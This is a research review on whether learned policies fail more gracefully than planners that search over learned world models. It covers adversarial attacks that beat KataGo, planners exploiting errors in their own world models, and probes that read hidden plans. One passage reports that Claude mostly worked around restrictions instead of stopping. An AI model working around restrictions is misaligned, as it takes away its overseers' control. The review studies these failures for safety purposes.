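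An agent can move purposefully to the wrong place because its world model is wrong or because its objective is wrong, so behaviour alone may not reveal the cause. Evaluating the real outcome with the planner's own cost distinguishes the two. On Wall, that cost was high when the plan failed, so the world model had mispredicted the outcome. If the real outcome has the low cost that the model predicted and the agent is still far from the goal, the objective is wrong. Making the world model more accurate fixes only prediction errors. With the original cost, planning with Singh's most accurate predictor reached 26% of distant goals, while planning with the least accurate one reached 80%.

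### Remedies and what they cost

With a short planning horizon, prediction errors have fewer steps to build up, but distant goals are harder to reach. In Alrasheed and colleagues' experiments with a learned model, a planner that observed only the first image and predicted five steps at a time succeeded in 23% of episodes. Predicting thirty steps raised this to 36% but took six times as much computation. A short-horizon planner given intermediate targets five steps ahead did much better, succeeding in 76% of episodes with replanning, but the targets came from an expert's solution to the same problem.

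Replanning after each observation corrects the planner's estimate of the current state. It raised success from 23% to 30% with the five-step horizon and from 36% to 52% with the thirty-step horizon. On Wall, where the standard procedure stops each search after ten iterations, CEM solved 54% of problems with its first plan and 88% by its second. Replanning lets an agent recover from walking into the wrong part of a room, but it comes too late if the first plan bursts a reactor.

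More frequent replanning can also make planning worse. In *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026), replanning after every block of actions instead of every five blocks cut average success from 61.5% to 40.5% under a fixed planning budget. Boney and colleagues point out that planners often start each search from the previous solution, which amounts to a longer search and gives them more opportunity to exploit the model's errors.

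Stopping the search early requires no extra computation, but someone has to test plans in advance to choose when to stop. On Wall, early stopping had a success rate of 0.56, compared with 0.76 for the round-trip check with all 30 iterations.

An ensemble is a group of separately trained world models. A planner can penalise plans for which their predictions differ, since the data probably don't determine the outcome there. Tian and colleagues tried this on Wall with five predictors, and the success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.61. However, this method requires training and running several models, and comparing their predictions doesn't reveal errors they all share. For example, models trained on the same wrong position labels can all make the same wrong prediction.

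Other penalties target unfamiliar plans directly. Boney and colleagues trained a network to remove noise from short stretches of recorded states and actions. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar stretches, and the planner subtracts these errors from the predicted reward. This penalty raised CEM's average return on Half-cheetah from 10,955 to 12,967, even though the world model was already an ensemble. It also made the gradient-based planner usable, with an average return of 12,796. Unlike the novelty scores that failed on Wall and Cube, the penalty considers actions together with states. However, it also discourages good new plans, so the agent explores less. Conservative methods for offline reinforcement learning make the same tradeoff when they lower their estimates for untried actions.

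Developers can instead add the missing data. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) corrects a planner's trajectories and fine-tunes the world model on them. Like DAgger, this method trains the system on the states it reaches itself. It requires a simulator or a safe place to test where bad plans lead.

A planner can also restrict its search to actions that a learned policy would propose. *Back on Track* (2026) samples plans close to the policy's own action, which reduces model exploitation but does not eliminate it. Alrasheed and colleagues used a world model and intermediate targets from demonstrations to choose among eight proposals from the robot policy π0. Success rose from 65% to 77% on sixteen tasks, and from 25% to 49% on variants of the training tasks. But on tasks with new objects or movements, the policy almost always failed, and so did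 the combined system, because none of the proposals it could choose from was good.

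## Do learned policies fail more gracefully than planners?

Restricting a planner to a policy's proposals makes sense only if the policy is safer than the planner. Beren Millidge argues in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* that it probably is. With enough computing power, a planner can find actions very different from any it has taken before, whereas an amortised policy can only apply the mapping it has learned.

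### Three predictions

Millidge's argument contains three predictions that experiments can test:

1. In new situations, an amortised policy's behaviour stays close to its past behaviour.
2. Developers can characterise that behaviour before they deploy the policy.
3. An amortised policy is less likely than a planner to gain ability suddenly from very little data.

An ideal amortised learner reproduces the distribution of solutions in its training data, and the first prediction follows from this. More computation only brings the learner closer to that distribution. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that solves the alignment problem. The internet contains no such book, so a better model will only get better at imitating present-day people speculating about the answer. A chess program that searches isn't limited in this way, because it needs only the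 rules and a great deal of computing power.

The second prediction relies partly on scaling laws, which describe how a network's average loss falls as its size and training data grow. A reader of the essay objects that these laws describe loss on familiar data, and that nobody can list all the unfamiliar data a system might meet. The BERT experiments support this objection, since ordinary accuracy did not show which versions relied on a shortcut.

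Another reader questions the first prediction. In reinforcement learning, developers spend much of any extra computation on gathering more experience. An agent that has explored everything will have both safe and dangerous solutions in its data, and removing the dangerous ones may be as hard as removing them from a planner's search.

Millidge adds a caveat to all three predictions. For some problems, the best learned mapping may itself carry out a search. Developers would then have a planner without knowing it, and would overestimate its safety and underestimate how far its abilities generalize. Millidge thinks a powerful search is hard to fit into a network with a fixed number of layers and no loops, but is unsure.

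### Four ways to measure grace

A test of these predictions needs a measure of graceful failure, and four are useful.

The rate of decline is how fast success falls as conditions move away from those in training. If S(d) is the success rate at distance d, the share of success remaining is S(d)/S(0). That share can mislead on its own. A system that falls from 90% to 60% keeps two thirds of its success, while one that falls from 30% to 25% keeps five sixths. Most people would still prefer the first, because it succeeds more often at both distances.

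The worst loss is the most damage the system does in any situation in a stated set. Tests can only put a lower bound on it, because an untested situation may be worse.

Detectability is how well a signal separates failures from successes before the damage occurs. AUROC measures this, as it did for adversarial plans.

Competence while wrong is the share of failures in which the system skilfully pursues a goal other than the intended one. A system with a lower share fails more gracefully, since a competent failure can do more harm than a clumsy one.

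The same system can fail gracefully by one measure and not by another. For example, if a robot freezes whenever its camera image looks strange, its success rate falls steeply, but its failures are harmless and easy to notice.

### Policies and planners trained on the same data

In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared six methods on 23 reward-free datasets of a point moving around simple mazes. Five train policies. The sixth, PLDM, learns a latent world model and plans with MPPI, one of the two search methods in the Wall experiments.

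The first maze has two rooms joined by a door. With three million steps of good recordings, the policies reached a goal in the other room in 86% to 100% of trials, and the planner did so in 80%. When the recordings included no trips through the door, four policies fell to between 8% and 26%, and the planner fell to 34%. The fifth policy, HILP, stayed at 100%. HILP learns to move in any chosen direction through a latent space where distance reflects the number of steps between two states, which may be why it could combine movements from separate rooms. How a policy represents its task can therefore matter more than whether the system plans.

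The planner also learned from less. It succeeded almost half the time after a few thousand recorded steps, when the policies did worse.

Sobal and colleagues trained each method on 5, 10, 20 or 40 small mazes and tested it on new layouts. Every method had succeeded at least 97% of the time when it trained and tested on a single maze, so they could all learn the task. Only the planner succeeded reliably on new layouts, and it did so even after training on just five mazes. The team measured each layout's distance from training by counting the squares that would have to change to match the nearest training maze. As this distance grew, the policies succeeded less often, while the planner's success rate held up.

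The planner probably did better because its world model has to learn what happens when the point moves or hits a wall, which is the same in every maze, whereas a policy has to learn the right way to go, which differs from maze to maze. The planner was slower, though, taking 13.4 seconds per episode in the two-room maze, while one of the policies took 0.12 seconds.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tests the same planner and three of the same policies in larger mazes, with 25 layouts for training and 20 new ones for testing. It adds a two-level planner. The upper level uses a world model that predicts long steps towards the goal, and the lower level works out the individual actions for the first long step. The table gives success rates on the new layouts by the length of the shortest route.

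| System | 5–8 squares | 9–12 squares | 13–16 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCIQL (policy) | 85% | 40% | 33% |
| HIQL (policy) | 88% | 73% | 48% |
| HILP (policy) | 48% | 20% | 10% |
| PLDM (planner) | 100% | 84% | 44% |
| PLDM with two levels | 100% | 95% | 83% |

The ordinary planner starts ahead of HIQL, the best policy, but declines faster. From the shortest routes to the longest, it keeps 44% of its success rate, while HIQL keeps 55%. A block-pushing task gave a similar result. As the goal moved from 25 to 75 steps away, an ordinary planner's success rate fell from 84% to 17% and HIQL's from 55% to 20%, while a two-level planner's fell only from 89% to 61%. HIQL also has two levels, with one policy choosing intermediate targets for the other, so splitting up the task can't fully explain the two-level planner's smaller decline. Longer routes are also harder in familiar mazes, so these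 figures reflect difficulty as well as novelty.

On a real robot arm, the ordinary planner never succeeded at picking up a cup and placing it elsewhere. The two-level planner succeeded in 70% of trials and a version of the π0.5 policy in 68%. With a box, the ordinary planner again never succeeded, while the two-level planner succeeded in 60% of trials and the policy in 36%. The comparison with the policy is looser, because the planners received a picture of the goal and the policy received an instruction in words. The ordinary planner failed because of its objective, as in the earlier experiments where a gripper had to move away from its target first. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* reports the same kind of problem in a maze with a deceptive route. The best planner that relied on a single cost reached 26.5% of its goals, and one that aimed for intermediate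 waypoints reached at least 78.8%.

These results all measure how quickly performance declines. They give little evidence about how much harm the worst failures could do, because a point that gets lost in a maze damages nothing. Sobal and colleagues also reversed the sign of the planner's objective, so that it maximised its distance from a target that was chasing it. With no further training, the planner evaded the chaser better than HILP did. A planner can apply its skill to a new objective immediately, which is useful but becomes dangerous if someone has made a mistake in the objective, because the planner can pursue it competently.

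### One Go network with and without search

Go allows a closer comparison, because the same network can act alone or as part of a planner. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has a network that proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. Without search, KataGo chooses directly from the proposals, like an amortised policy. With search, it uses the network to explore continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it explores before each move.

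*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by encouraging it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defended Go programs against new adversaries. KataGo's developer had produced the first by starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions that occur in the attack. The team produced the second by alternating nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The third was a new program they trained, which used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's.

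| Version of the Go program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | No search | 100% |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Original KataGo | 1 million | 82% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 72% |
| Practised on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practised on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
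| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Search made the original KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won most games at ten million visits per move, which take more than an hour on a good home computer. The adversary's win rate was lower at ten million visits than at one million, but each figure comes from 50 games, so the difference could be chance. For the version of KataGo with nine rounds of training, a moderate amount of search almost completely stopped one adversary but not another.

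Longer searches help here, whereas in the Wall task they produced worse plans. KataGo's search follows the exact rules of Go, so a deep enough search finds the capture and corrects the network's estimate. When a planner uses a learned world model, searching longer only adds predictions from the same flawed model. This suggests that search reduces errors when it can reach a true outcome, but may amplify them otherwise.

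The opponent in these tests searches for the worst case, so the win rates don't measure how often KataGo fails in ordinary games. But the tests show how easily a serious weakness can go unnoticed. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many people had played against it, yet Wang and colleagues know of no earlier use of these attacks. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

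KataGo's confidence gave almost no warning that it would lose. In games it lost, its network typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search did improve its judgement of decisive positions.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack is easy. The original adversary won no games against the first defended version of KataGo, but it won 92% after further training that used 8% as much computation as the defence. Another adversary found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91% of games at 512 visits. Developers who had tested only the old attacks would have concluded that the defence worked.

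### Planning inside a network

Millidge's caveat about hidden search is easiest to study in Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Two teams studied a network called DRC, which has no search program or separate world model. It runs three layers three times before each move and carries its internal activity over to the next.

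*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* counts a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. The researchers trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's activity at each square of the board whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

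Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used similar probes on harder levels and predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they edited the network's activity so that the probe read a different direction, the agent pushed the box in that direction in 49% of cases. Many of the failures involved directions that would have left the box stuck. The success rate was 82.5% when they counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without an obvious dead end. If they stopped editing after imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

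These results show that the plans influence behaviour, but the two teams describe the process differently. The first team thinks it strongly resembles a search that works from both ends at once. Taufeeque and colleagues reserve the word "search" for a process that generates several plans, estimates the value of each and picks the best. They found no sign of such values, and tentatively conclude that the network improves one plan step by step. They also cite Jenner and colleagues (2024), who found evidence of look-ahead in the chess network Leela Chess Zero, so Sokoban is probably not a special case.

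DRC is not a purely amortised policy, because it benefits from extra computation at run time. Making it wait for six steps before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7%, though the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. The network had also learned to gain computation time by walking in circles before it touched a box. Making it wait at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles.

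The planning only partly carried over to new problems. The original network accepts only boards of 10 by 10 squares, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its final layers with a simple readout that works on a board of any size, and left the rest unchanged. This version solved 45% of new levels within the original size limit, 19% of those that exceeded it in one dimension, and 13% of those that exceeded it in both. Larger levels are harder anyway, and the readout matched the original network's choices only about 78% of the time on levels of medium difficulty, so the team can't attribute the whole decline to the planning. A cleaner test used long zigzag corridors, which take many steps but little ingenuity to solve. The network solved every corridor up to 15 squares wide and none from 16 upwards, regardless of how much time it had to compute.

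This network fails gracefully in some respects. When a level becomes unsolvable, the agent walks in circles until time runs out, which does no further damage, but it can't undo the push that ruined the level. Circling before the first push might warn an observer that the plan is unfinished, since the network's plans were less accurate when it began to circle than at comparable moments in other levels. Nobody has tested a monitor based on this. Probes might also reveal where the agent plans to push a box before it does so, and Taufeeque and colleagues hope that reading out goals this way will help people catch goal misgeneralization.

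### Reasoning and hybrid systems

A language model can plan over several passes through its network, even if no single pass contains a search. Each word it writes becomes input for the next pass, so it can propose a course of action, find a fault in it and try another. Millidge's essay identifies this as a second place where a planner could form. Readers added that people can also build an explicit planner around a language model, for instance by having the model suggest options and a separate program choose among them.

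The number of drafts limits how far such a hybrid can move from the model's own behaviour. Suppose the model drafts n answers independently and a scorer picks one by any rule. If each draft is dangerous with probability p, then the chance that any of the n drafts is dangerous is at most np, and so is the chance that the scorer picks a dangerous one. If p is one in a million and n is 1,000, the risk is at most one in a thousand.

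When a scorer picks the best of n drafts from a model, any given draft becomes at most n times as likely as it would be under the model alone. A planner that searches freely over actions has no such limit. The guarantee weakens quickly when the system makes many choices in a row. With n drafts at each of T steps, a given course of action can become up to nᵀ times as likely, so ten drafts at each of six steps allow a factor of a million. The risk can come close to the limit if the scorer overrates dangerous drafts, as a world model overrates some plans.

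Amortising a planner's choices into a policy doesn't fix a flawed scorer. Developers can use a reward model to filter a language model's drafts at run time, or train the language model on the same reward model so that it produces high-scoring answers on the first attempt. One reader of the essay points out that comparing these two methods is nearly a direct comparison of a planner with an amortised policy. Earlier experiments found that both methods can over-optimise a flawed reward model, though the damage grows according to a different formula in each.

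Unlike separate drafts, the steps in a long chain of reasoning each depend on the ones before. The final action can be very unlike the model's immediate response, so knowing that response may not help a developer predict the action. The extra steps can lead a model to notice a mistake and stop, or to find a way past an obstacle. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping. This behaviour is competent but wrong. It doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed, since training on tasks that reward persistence could produce the same habit.

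Some hybrids check their own proposals. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) studied planning agents that generate their own intermediate targets. Most of them accepted every target they generated and behaved erratically when pursuing impossible ones. Adding a learned evaluator that rejects infeasible targets significantly improved several kinds of agent. The two-level planner for mazes and robots uses a simpler safeguard that keeps its long strides within the range that occurred in training. Neither safeguard prevents an agent from pursuing a target that is feasible but unwanted.

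### Judging the predictions

The table compares each of Millidge's predictions with the evidence on each measure. "For" means that the evidence favours amortised policies over planners.

| Prediction | Rate of decline | Worst loss | Detectability | Competence while wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour stays close to past behaviour | Against: policies did worse in new mazes, except on some of the longest routes | Mixed: planners seek out overrated plans, but KataGo lost most often without search | Mixed: familiar behaviour is easy to recognise but can look normal while it is wrong | Against: robot arms skilfully carried out the wrong familiar task |
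| Developers can characterise it before deployment | Mixed: average answers and straight lines are predictable, but identical training can produce different rules | Against: KataGo's weakness went unnoticed for years | Mixed: developers can compute a default answer in advance, but confidence can mislead | Partly for: training histories predicted which objects maze agents preferred |
| Ability grows less suddenly | Untested | For: more search makes a planner stronger without retraining | Partly for: a policy's strength is easier to measure if it has no search setting | Untested |

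On the first prediction, a defender of policies can reply that success rates don't measure how much harm a failure does. A policy that gets lost in a new maze does no damage, but a planner that finds an unexpected route might. The round-trip study gives this reply some force, because planners there sought out actions that their world models misjudged. But familiar behaviour can be harmful if the world has changed. A delivery robot that keeps to its usual route after a bridge has collapsed could drive off the edge. Small mistakes can also compound and carry a policy far from familiar states without any search.

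The best argument for the second prediction is that a policy is easy to test. It gives an answer in one pass, so a developer can try it on a huge number of inputs and train an adversary to find the ones where it fails. Planners have the advantage that a person can inspect the objective, which is written down separately, and the predicted outcome before the planner acts. A person can also change the objective without retraining the world model. But inspection helps least with adversarial plans, where it is needed most, because their predicted outcomes look excellent.

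The third prediction has the clearest support. KataGo's network played about as well as a top-100 European player without search, and much better than any human with 4,096 visits per move and no new data. Sobal and colleagues' planner also did better than the policies when trained on a few thousand recorded steps. One objection is that learned networks gain abilities abruptly too, as Gray's transformers did when they learned the withheld rule late in training. A skeptic could also point out that DRC learned to benefit from extra thinking time without anyone building a planner. A developer can limit the number of visits in an explicit search more easily than they can limit a search that a network has learned to perform inside its layers or in the text it writes before it acts.
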